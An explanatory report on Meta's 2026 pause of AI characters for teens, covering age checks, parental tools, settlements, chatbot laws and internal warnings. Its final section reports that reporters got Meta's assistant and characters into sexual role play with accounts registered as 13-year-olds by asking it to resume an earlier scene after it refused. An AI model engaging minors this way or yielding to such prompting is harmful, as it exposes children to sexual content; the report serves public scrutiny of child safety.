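- check profiles, images, posts and comments for signs that users have admitted to an age different from the one they gave
- treat anyone it believes to be under 18, but whose exact age it can't estimate, as under 18 until that person verifies their age
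- ask users whom it predicts to be under 13 for proof of age, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days
- run a timely appeal process for people who say it got their age wrong.

The third order matters most for the characters because it makes Meta's suspicion that a user is a teen enough to restrict the account, and the user has to disprove it. Meta had already described its January pause in much the same terms, so the order mainly prevents the company from abandoning the practice in New Mexico. It doesn't protect teens whom the software never suspects. The court's separate ban on romantic or sexual chatbot conversations with minors would also fail to protect them if Meta relies on its age estimates to enforce it.

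The orders last five years and apply to Facebook and Instagram accounts in New Mexico, but not to WhatsApp. Meta must file progress reports with the court every six months, the first by 31 December 2026 unless an appeal suspends the order. The court did not require those reports to include error rates.

New Mexico, Florida and Texas did not join the August agreement. According to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, argued that the agreement didn't go as far as what his state had already won. On age checks, the agreement is stricter in at least one respect, because it limits how many minors Meta may mistake for adults, while the New Mexico order sets no numerical limit.

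## The protections and parental controls on the assistant teens kept

Meta's assistant follows stricter rules on accounts it treats as teens' than on adults' accounts. When Meta announced the pause, it called these rules "default, age-appropriate protections". A content standard applies automatically, but a set of additional tools works only after a parent links an account to the teen's. Meta added most of those tools after the pause, between April and October 2026.

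### The 13+ setting

Meta introduced the 13+ setting for Instagram Teen Accounts in October 2025, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It covers the posts teens see and their conversations with the assistant. Meta aims to keep the assistant from giving replies that "would feel out of place in a 13+ movie".

Meta hasn't published the full rules behind that goal. It gave some examples on its help page for parents and more in a July post about teens in distress (Meta, 2026).

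| What a teen raises | What Meta intends the assistant to do |
|---|---|
| Sexual or romantic conversation | Decline, and suggest a safer topic or a source of help |
| Recipes for alcoholic drinks | Decline, and suggest a safer topic |
| Risky stunts, profanity | Follow stricter guidelines than for adults |
| Eating disorders | Decline to discuss them, and point to help where appropriate |
| Suicide or self-harm | Give crisis helplines, and encourage the teen to talk to a parent or another trusted adult |

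Most of these rules cover particular topics, and they are easiest to apply when the topic is obvious. A 14-year-old who asks how few calories a runner can get by on may be training for a race or starving herself. Meta's examples don't make clear how the assistant should answer her.

Meta's description of how the assistant handles suicide changed during 2026. On a help page from April or May, Meta wrote that the assistant "will not engage" with teens on the subject and would point to help when appropriate. By July, the company had asked more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teen mental health to review the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts. Meta said it was using their comments to make sure the assistant acknowledged a teen's feelings and didn't shut the conversation down too quickly.

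That correction is sensible, because a teen who confides in a chatbot and gets only a phone number may conclude that the subject is forbidden. It also makes the assistant's job harder, because a sympathetic reply that still sends the teen to a person requires judgement in every conversation, while a flat refusal is simple to check. Meta published a favourable comment from one psychologist, Ji-yeon Lee, about the rigour of the review, but no figures on how many of the responses the clinicians found appropriate.

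The 13+ setting also doesn't check accuracy. Meta warns parents on its help page that AI makes things up "with total confidence" and that teens should double-check its answers. A wrong answer about the causes of the First World War would still meet the film-rating standard, and homework is one of the main uses for which Meta kept the assistant available to teens.

### Why Meta reworded the film comparison

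Meta first described the setting as guided by PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The Motion Picture Association, the film industry body behind that rating, objected. The two later reached an agreement, and on 7 May 2026 Meta edited its April post about parental tools to reflect it.

In the edited version, Meta describes its AI features for teens as "inspired by 13+ movie ratings criteria and parent feedback". In a note at the end, Meta adds that it didn't work with the MPA on the settings, and that the association doesn't rate content on Instagram or endorse Meta's approach. Meta drew on the MPA's public guidelines because parents already knew them. It also acknowledges in the note that its moderation systems are "not the same as a movie ratings board".

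Meta hasn't published the terms of the agreement, but the association's concern is fairly clear from the note. A film rating is useful to parents because people outside the studio watched the film and chose the rating. Nobody outside Meta had rated the chatbot this way, but a parent who saw "PG-13" attached to it could reasonably have assumed that someone had. Meta announced no change to the assistant's behaviour along with the new wording, so the edit seems to have corrected the description without changing the product.

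The comparison would be loose even if the association had approved it. A ratings board judges a finished film that is the same for every viewer, while the assistant writes a new reply to each message. Film ratings also deal mostly with what appears on screen, such as violence, nudity and swearing. They are little help with problems that arise only in conversation, such as a lonely teenager talking to the assistant for three hours every night, even if nothing in the chats is objectionable.

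Meta gets outside advice from its AI Wellbeing Expert Council, introduced in April 2026. The council combines members of Meta's existing advisory groups on suicide and self-harm, youth, and body image with new specialists in responsible AI. The new members have ties to institutions including the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the University of Michigan. Meta staff meet the council regularly to get its comments on planned AI features for teens, and the council helped design the topic insights described below. Meta mentions no power to delay or veto a feature and no plan to publish the council's advice, so the council's role is only advisory.

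### Topic insights

The first new parental tool was topic insights, the list of subjects that Meta began showing supervising parents in April 2026. The list is in an "Insights" tab in the app or on the web.

Meta's software sorts a teen's messages into 16 broad topics, among them School, Entertainment, Relationships, Spirituality and Vehicles. The parent sees a list of at most ten topics from the past seven days. The list doesn't include the teen's messages or the assistant's replies, and the teen can see it too. A topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer, which is useful because parents may most want to know about the questions it refused.

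A parent can tap a topic to see the categories inside it, but Meta explains on its help page that a question in any one category brings up all of them. If a boy asks how to treat a sprained ankle, his mother sees "Health and Well-being", and tapping it shows her physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. She would see the same list if he had asked about drugs.

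The list has other gaps:

- Messages that are very short or lack context produce no topic at all.
- Each list covers only one app, so a parent looking at Instagram doesn't see what the teen asked on Messenger.
- Older topics drop off after a week, so a parent who checks every second Sunday misses half of them.

Topic insights are especially weak at showing whether a teen has begun to treat the assistant as a companion. The Relationships topic includes "Interactions with AI" along with friendships, families and parenting. A teen who asks for advice about an argument with her brother and a teen who tells the assistant it is her only friend would probably both show up under "Relationships".

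Meta presents the list mainly as a reason for parents and teens to talk. It published 11 suggested questions for parents, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, such as "Is there anything you would just never tell AI?" The accompanying tips recommend that parents look at the topics with their teen rather than alone. The list's vagueness matters less when the teen can fill in the details than when the teen doesn't want to talk.

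### Alerts about suicide and self-harm

Meta decided that a weekly list wasn't enough for suicide and self-harm. In February 2026 it announced that it would tell supervising parents when a teen repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to either subject. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was also working on a similar alert for conversations with AI, which it launched on 16 July.

The alert on AI conversations is more sensitive than the one on searches. A teen has to search several times within a short period to set off the search alert, but Meta wants a single clear reference to self-harm to be enough in a chat, even if the teen words it subtly. The process has several steps:

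1. A dedicated AI system looks for signs of risk in teens' conversations with the assistant, using signals that Meta developed with experts.
2. A person reviews every conversation the system flags.
3. If the reviewer finds real signs of risk, or can't tell what the teen meant, Meta alerts the parent.
4. The parent receives the alert along with expert advice on how to raise the subject.

Meta accepts that this will sometimes alarm parents without cause. That is probably the right way to err in a first version, since a needless conversation usually does much less harm than a missed warning. Human review should remove the most obvious mistakes, such as an alert about an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. But the reviewers only see what the software flags, so they can't catch a case it missed.

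Review also takes time, and Meta doesn't say how long a parent might wait. The company is building a way for the assistant to bring in emergency services when a teen or adult is in immediate danger. Meta already alerts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. It gave no launch date for extending this to conversations with the assistant.

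The alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, for parents who use supervision on Instagram. Meta planned to extend them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). On 29 October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that Meta was extending the search alerts to Facebook and would also notify parents about conversations with the assistant.

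Alerting parents reduces teens' privacy. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety nonprofit ConnectSafely, pushed for the alerts and defended them in Meta's announcement. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* repeats the argument that teens have a right to privacy, but parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. That argument is harder to apply when a teen's distress has to do with the parent, as with a teen who expects to be thrown out for being gay. Meta's July post describes no exception for such a teen and doesn't explain whether teens learn that an alert has gone out. If teens come to expect alerts, some may stop telling the assistant things that would have led it to give them a helpline number.

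### Limited Content and the Meta AI app

Parents who find the 13+ setting too permissive can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content. Meta announced it for Instagram in October 2025 and extended it to conversations with the assistant in July 2026. Under Limited Content, the assistant declines a broader range of prompts. Meta gives no example of a prompt that the 13+ setting allows and Limited Content blocks, so parents have to choose it without knowing what their teen will lose. A stricter filter might reasonably block a horror story, but it might also block a question about contraception that a 16-year-old would rather not ask at home.

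Until October 2026, none of these tools covered the separate Meta AI app, so a supervised teen could ask there about a subject they wanted to keep off the list. According to Hutchinson, Meta closed most of that gap on 5 October by bringing supervision to the app, with both the seven-day topic list and the switch to Limited Content. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) calls the tools global, and CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026) confirms that Japan got them on the same day.

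WhatsApp remains the large exception, because Meta left it out when it announced topic insights and the self-harm alerts. These tools may show nothing about a teen who talks to the assistant mainly on WhatsApp.

### What applies without a parent

The table separates the protections every recognised teen gets from those that need a supervising parent.

| Protection | Needs parental supervision? | Apps | Countries |
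|---|---|---|---|
| 13+ setting | No | Conversations with the assistant on teens' accounts | First on Instagram in four countries, later more widely |
| Referral to helplines | No | Conversations with the assistant | No limit stated |
| Contact with emergency services | No | Still in development | Not announced |
| Topic insights | Yes | Instagram, Facebook and Messenger from April 2026; Meta AI app from October | Five at first, with a worldwide rollout planned within weeks; worldwide in the Meta AI app |
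| Suicide and self-harm alerts | Yes | Instagram from July 2026; Facebook announced in October | Four at first; worldwide planned by the end of 2026 |
| Limited Content for AI chats | Yes | Instagram from July 2026; Meta AI app from October | Worldwide in the Meta AI app |

To illustrate the difference, suppose a 15-year-old in Canada sends the assistant four messages on Instagram in November 2026. If Meta's systems work as it describes, the results should look roughly like this.

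| Her message | What the assistant does | What a supervising parent sees | What an unsupervised teen's parent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a quadratic equation | Helps | "Academics" | Nothing |
| A request for a margarita recipe | Declines and suggests something else | Probably "Lifestyle", which includes food and drink | Nothing |
| "hey" | Replies | Nothing, because the message is too short to classify | Nothing |
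| A hint that she has been hurting herself | Gives a helpline and encourages her to tell someone | An alert, once a reviewer has read the conversation | Nothing |

The assistant treats a teen the same way whether or not a parent is supervising, unless the parent has chosen Limited Content. Supervision mostly affects who else finds out about the teen's conversations with the assistant.

The number of teens with a supervising parent therefore matters, but Meta hasn't released it. In April 2026 Meta reported that the number of American teens enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, which could mean a rise from 2% of teens to 5%, or from 20% to 45%. The lower range is more likely because companies tend to publish a growth rate without a total when the total is small, though this is weak evidence.

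Default settings reach far more people than tools that parents have to find and switch on. A very high share of younger American teens keep their Teen Account restrictions, which shows how rarely families change the defaults. That may be partly because teens need a parent's permission, but the same inertia also makes parents less likely to set up optional tools. Most of the protection teens get from Meta probably comes from the 13+ setting, and very little from the parental tools.

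### Parents still can't turn the assistant off

In October 2025 Meta planned to let parents switch off characters but not the assistant, and nothing it has announced since changes that. Its help page lists three things a supervising parent can do: see how long a teen spends on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram, limit that time, and schedule breaks. The tools from July and October 2026 added alerts and Limited Content.

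Parents can use Limited Content to narrow what the assistant will discuss, and the parental controls built into most phones to block the separate Meta AI app. They can't remove the assistant from Instagram, so a parent who wants it gone completely has to block Instagram too.

According to ABC News, OpenAI requires users aged 13 to 18 to get a parent's consent before they use ChatGPT, and Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. Meta gives every teen on its apps the assistant by default and lets parents see part of how their teens use it. Teens can easily ignore a consent rule, so OpenAI's may not keep many of them out, but it at least treats the decision as the parent's.

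### Fairplay's objection

Josh Golin, executive director of Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, criticized topic insights on the day they launched. In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (2026), he accused Meta of "once again putting the burden on parents" instead of building a safe product.

Golin had made the same argument about the search alerts in February. Golin told Fortune that all children deserve protection, whether or not their parents use Meta's supervision tools. If a product isn't safe for teens without a parent stepping in, Golin said, "it shouldn't be marketed to teens at all". Golin also thought the timing was tactical, since Meta was then on trial in two states over harm to children.

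In Fairplay's April statement, Golin also claimed that the main function of Meta's chatbots is to keep young people on its apps by encouraging unhealthy emotional attachments, and he called on Meta to "pull the plug on chatbots for minors". Meta had already announced the removal of the characters, so the demand amounts to removing the assistant as well. The statement contains no evidence about the assistant in particular. The charge of emotional manipulation fits a flirtatious character much better than a chatbot that helps with algebra, though a teen can form an attachment to either.

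Meta says the parental tools add to protections that every teen already has. It describes topic insights as a complement to the 13+ setting, and the assistant gives out helpline numbers whether or not a parent is watching. There is also good reason to involve parents in some of this, because they know things about their child that no company does and can sit with the child that same evening.

Golin's objection is strongest against the self-harm alerts. Meta believes its system can recognise a teen at risk, but it alerts only parents who have enrolled in supervision. An unsupervised teen who writes the same words gets only a helpline number, at least until Meta finishes its link to the emergency services. Teens with distant or overwhelmed parents seem the least likely to have supervision and may well need help more than most. Meta can't easily alert every parent, because without supervision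 it often doesn't know who the parent is. It could partly fix the problem by offering unsupervised teens a live conversation with a trained counsellor.

The objection is weaker against topic insights and Limited Content. If the 13+ setting works, these are optional extras that leave nobody worse off, but a list of topics won't make up for a setting that fails. Either way, the assistant's behaviour with teens whose parents have never opened the settings matters more. Fairplay is sceptical about that too, citing a 2025 report it co-wrote on the failures of Instagram's teen safety tools.

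### What the August 2026 settlement adds

Meta could change most of these protections at will until August 2026, when its agreement with the attorneys general made some of its teen settings legally binding. The agreement is a consent judgment, a court order whose terms both sides accepted. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to PPC Land.

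The states had sued over Instagram and Facebook themselves. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) summarises their central allegation, that Meta designed harmful features that drive compulsive use. The remedies therefore deal mainly with time limits, notifications, feeds and like counts.

Meta puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, somewhat more than the figure California announced. Participating states receive about $12.7 billion of it. Meta will release the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teens and make matching payments.

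None of the new protections Meta lists mentions AI. The closest is the term on age-appropriate content, which requires Meta to keep placing teens in its own 13+ setting by default. Most of the agreement's terms last ten years, but Meta doesn't specify which ones expire sooner.

This term may protect the assistant's rules, depending on how a court reads it. Meta has written that the 13+ setting "also applies to conversations with Meta AI", so a state could argue that loosening the assistant's rules for teens would breach the agreement. Meta could reply that the term covers posts and accounts on Instagram and Facebook, which is what the lawsuit was about. The states would also have to rely on a standard that Meta wrote and describes only through examples. New Mexico has a stronger position because its own court directly banned romantic or sexual conversations between Meta AI and minors.

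The agreement may help indirectly by getting more parents to set up supervision, which Meta must encourage them to do. Meta must also tell supervising parents when a teen tries to change a protective setting or links a second account. Teens can easily use a second account to avoid supervision, so that notice could make the other tools more reliable.

The new time limits may barely restrict teens' use of the assistant. Meta has six months from 27 August 2026 to make the required product changes, including the two-hour daily limit and the overnight block. Both exempt direct messages so that teens can stay in touch with friends and family. Teens reach the assistant through the same inbox, and Meta hasn't explained whether those conversations count as direct messages. The limits also cover only Instagram and Facebook, so a teen locked out of Instagram at midnight could still use the assistant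 in the Meta AI app.

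## Why Meta separated the characters from the assistant

Meta's January announcement was mostly about its development plans. Mosseri and Wang wrote that the new version of the characters was meant "to give people an even better experience", and they presented the assistant as a source of information and education. They didn't argue that the characters were more dangerous than the assistant, and they didn't mention the reports of sexual conversations or the coming trials.

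Meta's spokespeople said little to explain the separation. Vogel's explanation, that Meta didn't want to build the controls twice, is about engineering effort. According to Peters, Meta also told TechCrunch that parents had asked for more insight into their teens' conversations with characters and more control over them. That is a good reason to build controls, but it doesn't explain why parents should be able to turn off the characters and not the assistant.

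The October post comes closest to giving a reason for the separation. In it, Meta's executives wrote that parents worry about who their teens interact with, what they see and whether they spend their time well. The first concern arguably fits characters better than a homework helper, because characters are more like people. But the post applies all three concerns to teens' use of AI in general, and the last two fit the assistant just as well.

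### Attachment to a persona

Teens may become attached to AI characters, which is one plausible reason to treat characters differently from the assistant. A character has a name, a face and a consistent manner, and it remembers what the user tells it. Over many conversations, a teen may come to feel she knows the character, confide in it and prefer it to people. Meta presents the assistant as a tool, so she has less reason to think of it as a friend.

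The best-known case involves Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024, and his mother's lawsuit alleged that he became emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. Dawn (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with the startup, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. A settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused a death.

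Character.AI had announced a ban on teens the previous autumn, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The ban gave Meta a precedent for removing characters, but it offers less guidance on whether to keep an assistant, because Character.AI built its business around characters.

People can get attached to a chatbot without an invented persona, though. Meta's assistant also has a name, remembers details between conversations and can speak in a familiar voice. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, also faced scrutiny over deaths that families and others linked to chatbots. Meta had already limited teens to a short list of characters on approved subjects. A teen might get attached to a chess coach character, but not obviously more readily than to an assistant she talks to every night.

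### What surveys can show about attachment

A Common Sense Media survey, which Ortutay cited in October 2025, found that over 70% of teens had tried AI companions and that half used them regularly. Those figures could support removing the characters or count against keeping the assistant, depending on how the survey defined a companion, which Ortutay's article doesn't explain.

The survey may have counted general assistants that teens use for company, as well as chatbots designed as friends or fictional people. If so, some of the behaviour that worries parents was already happening in the kind of product Meta kept. If not, a large majority of teens have tried something like Meta's characters.

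Neither figure measures attachment directly. The 70% includes teens who tried a companion only once, and the gap between the figures suggests that roughly a fifth of teens tried one without becoming regular users. Even regular use can range from asking about football trivia to confiding in a companion every night.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, is less worried about AI companions. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), it argues that most young people use companions as a tool and "don't confuse them with a friend". It counts AI tutors, coaches and therapists as companions, so its category overlaps heavily with what a general assistant does.

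ITIF also lists emotional support among the reasons young people use these chatbots, and critics worry about that use most. A teen can know that a chatbot is software and still depend on it. But if ITIF is right about most users, Meta took a harmless tool away from many teens to protect a minority.

A better test of Meta's division would be to ask the same teens the same questions about both products, such as how often they turn to each one when they are upset and whether they have told it something they haven't told anyone else. Neither the Common Sense figures nor ITIF's argument includes that comparison.

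### The assistant under California's law

Legal definitions of companion chatbots offer another way to check the distinction Meta drew between its characters and its assistant. California's governor approved SB 243, a law regulating companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, four days before Meta announced that it planned to add a switch for turning off characters.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The law doesn't define "social needs", but it mentions two ways of meeting them, which are having humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions.

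Meta's assistant clearly meets the first two conditions and probably meets the third. It can discuss a teen's falling-out with a friend on Monday and remember it on Thursday. The definition depends on what the assistant can do, whether or not a teen uses it that way.

The law then excludes three kinds of bot, and none is a good fit for the assistant:

- **Bots used only for certain practical purposes**, such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. The assistant does some of this work, but the word "only" rules it out.
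- **Video game bots** that keep to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. The assistant has no such limits.
- **Stand-alone voice devices** that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. The assistant in Instagram or WhatsApp isn't a device. Meta might have a better argument for its AI glasses.

The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the law's broad definition might cover virtual assistants with seemingly innocuous purposes. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, advised that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies. Meta therefore couldn't avoid the law just by describing its assistant as educational.

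New York's earlier law is somewhat narrower than California's. It refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's definition doesn't mention either ability. The assistant's memory would still count towards New York's test.

SB 243 could in some cases exempt a character but not the assistant. If the maker of What Lens Bro, the camera adviser, had instructed it to refuse every subject except lenses, Meta could argue that the character gives only technical assistance and is exempt, while the assistant, which will talk about loneliness, is not. The pause instead removed What Lens Bro for teens and kept the assistant.

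SB 243 doesn't ban teens from using companion chatbots. For users it knows to be minors, a company must disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. It must also maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Meta could have met these requirements for both products without removing either, so the law didn't require the pause.

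### The assistant under the GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced on 28 October 2025, would go much further by requiring companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. If the assistant counted as a companion, Meta would have to remove it for teens too.

The version of the bill pending in January 2026 covered chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. Billie, Meta's former "ride-or-die companion", would clearly have met that definition. The assistant is harder to classify because the definition depends on what a chatbot is designed to do. Meta could cite homework help and web search as evidence that the assistant has a different purpose, while a prosecutor could cite its memory, its celebrity voices and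 Meta's own suggestion that a teen ask it how to comfort a friend.

The EFF thought this definition would "easily sweep in" general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. On that reading, it would also cover Meta's assistant. The original bill also required age verification for nearly every AI chatbot, so Meta couldn't have avoided the bill entirely by successfully arguing that its assistant wasn't a companion.

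The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended bill on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The new definition, in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) as reported on 11 May, has two parts. The chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. While doing so, it must also do at least one of the following:

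1. Persistently suggest affection for the user, or engage in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures.
2. Present a persistent identity, persona or character, and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

The second option closely resembles Meta's distinction. Most of Meta's characters are fictional and have a persistent persona, but the assistant doesn't claim to be a fictional person. But the ban would cover a character only if it simulated a relationship or emotional interaction, so a sports bot that only recites scores might remain legal for teens.

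The assistant is more exposed under the first option. Suppose a 16-year-old tells it every evening for a month that she feels left out at school, and it replies with sympathy. She is making emotional disclosures, and a court could decide that the replies simulate an emotional interaction. Meta's 2026 effort to have the assistant acknowledge a distressed teen's feelings might strengthen that case.

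EFF agreed that the amended bill had a narrower focus but still had questions about its reach. The table shows how each definition applies to Meta's two products.

| Definition | Characters | Assistant | Effect on teens' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Covered unless a narrow exemption applies | Probably covered | Allowed, with safeguards |
| GUARD Act as introduced | Covered if designed for simulated friendship or emotional interaction | Uncertain, because its intended purpose matters | Banned if covered |
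| GUARD Act as amended | Covered if they simulate a relationship or emotional interaction | Uncertain, because of emotional disclosures | Banned if covered |

The amended bill also separates two dangers that public debate about Meta often mixed. Its ban for minors covers only companions, but its criminal penalties for sexual material and for pushing minors towards suicide or violence apply to all chatbots except narrow, single-purpose ones. A company could therefore keep an assistant available to teens, but would face fines of up to $250,000 per offence if it knowingly or recklessly offered one that engaged minors in sexually explicit conduct.

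### Warnings inside Meta

Some Meta staff had objected to companion chatbots two years before the pause, according to emails and messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit against the company. *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Aaj News, describes these documents, which became public on 26 January 2026, three days after Meta announced the pause.

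In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. Sinha didn't think it was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that staff should push to block it.

In other messages, from March 2024, two employees discussed "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18. One of them wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried in an email that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for that.

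The documents in the filing are second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg thought, because they include no messages or memos that he wrote. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teens. But according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he asked for a policy "less restrictive than proposed" and for adults to have racier conversations. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had given instructions not to make explicit AIs available to younger users.

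The documents show that Meta's staff saw a particular danger in romantic companions. They are weaker evidence of why Meta later removed every character, because by October 2025 Meta said it had already barred teens from the romantic ones. None of the messages Reuters described compares a hobby character with the assistant.

### The assistant's value to Meta

Meta also had a commercial reason to keep the assistant. It is built into the apps that teens already use, and Meta had promoted it to hundreds of millions of users. Removing it for everyone under 18 would have disrupted a central product and might have led those teens to use ChatGPT instead. The characters were easier to give up, especially since Meta was planning to replace them.

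The March 2024 exchange offers some support for this. The staff wanted a switch for "GenAI", a term broad enough to include the assistant, and did not get it. The switch Meta promised parents in October 2025 covered only the characters, the less important product, and left the assistant on.

Other companies have tried to protect their main products in a similar way. NPR reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). A company that has already separated "characters" from its "assistant" can more easily argue that restrictions on companions shouldn't apply to the assistant.

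Still, McQue's report is mainly about Google, and none of the internal messages Reuters described shows Meta weighing the assistant's commercial value against teens' safety. The commercial explanation fits what Meta did, but so do more innocent ones. A company that cared only about teens might also keep a homework tool and remove entertainment characters.

Meta's position on parents is harder to defend. The company gives them no way to turn off the assistant, but when New Mexico asked for court-ordered changes in the spring of 2026, a Meta spokesperson objected that the state's proposals would "infringe on parental rights" (Fortune, 2026).

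### Pressure before the trials

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after investigators created decoy accounts of children aged 14 and younger, which received sexually explicit material. The state's lawyer told the jury that Meta had misled the public about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*. The dispute did not initially involve chatbots, but at a hearing on 7 November 2025, New Mexico won a fight to include Meta's chatbot records in the case, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported.

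Meta then asked the court to bar references to chatbots, self-harm and several other subjects from the trial. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who had previously defended Meta, told Wired (*Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health*, 2026) that some of Meta's requests were standard but that the one about chatbots seemed "quite aggressive". He added that it was hard for an outsider to know whether Meta had a specific reason for it. One possible reason is that the original complaint concerned other harms.

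The main events came close together.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports sexual role play by Meta's chatbots | Aaj News |
| August 2025 | Reuters reports that Meta's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children; Meta calls this an error | Aaj News |
| Months before the pause | The Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general open investigations into Meta and other companies | Engadget |
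| Autumn 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on teens | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor approves SB 243 | California Legislature |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta promises a parental switch for characters only | Mosseri and Wang |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley introduces the GUARD Act | U.S. Senate |
| 7 November 2025 | New Mexico wins the hearing on chatbot records | Axios |
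| 7 January 2026 | Court filings reveal the Character.AI and Google settlements | Dawn |
| 21 January 2026 | Wired reports Meta's request to bar mention of chatbots | Wired |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announces the pause | Mosseri and Wang |
| 26 January 2026 | New Mexico's internal Meta documents become public | Aaj News |
| Last week of January 2026 | Meta's Los Angeles trial is due to start | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
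| Early February 2026 | The New Mexico trial is due to start | Engadget |

The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the trials influenced Meta. New Mexico accused the company of overstating its safety, and characters that teens could still open would have been an easy example to cite. After the pause, Meta could tell jurors and reporters that it had removed the characters. Oreskovic noted that Meta disclosed the change "quietly".

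But a pause in January 2026 couldn't change what Meta had done in 2024 or remove the documents New Mexico already had. The announcement also drew attention to chatbots in the same week that news broke of Meta's attempt to keep the subject out of court. Replacing the characters would have given Meta a reason to suspend them even without a trial. Meta's summary of its August 2026 agreement with attorneys general contains no term on AI characters, which suggests the characters weren't central to every case Meta faced.

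In October 2025, three months before the pause, Josh Golin of Fairplay told the Associated Press that Meta's new content restrictions for teens were about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see" and reassuring parents. He was inferring Meta's motives for Instagram's film-style content settings, but the same explanation could apply to the characters.

The trials may explain why Meta acted in late January, but Meta had already separated the two products on 17 October, when it offered parents a switch for the characters but not for the assistant. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act and New Mexico won access to the chatbot records after that date, so the press reports of April and August 2025 are more likely to have influenced the separation.

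## Whether tests found the assistant safer than the characters

Removing the characters and keeping the assistant would make most sense as a safety measure if the assistant had done better in tests on teenagers' accounts. A newspaper and a children's advocacy group tested both products in 2025. Both products failed badly, and neither tester's results show which was worse.

These tests all predate the pause, and Meta has since changed the assistant, so they are better evidence about the products Meta was choosing between than about the assistant teens use today.

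### The Wall Street Journal's conversations

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes how Meta's assistant and characters made by users behaved with users of different ages. Reporters began the tests in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations over several months, using some Instagram accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They wanted to know whether a chatbot would take part in sexual role play with a minor or while posing as one. They didn't score the conversations.

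Both the assistant and the characters went along with testers' scenes. The assistant did so with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused at first or tried to change the subject, but testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. A Meta employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13.

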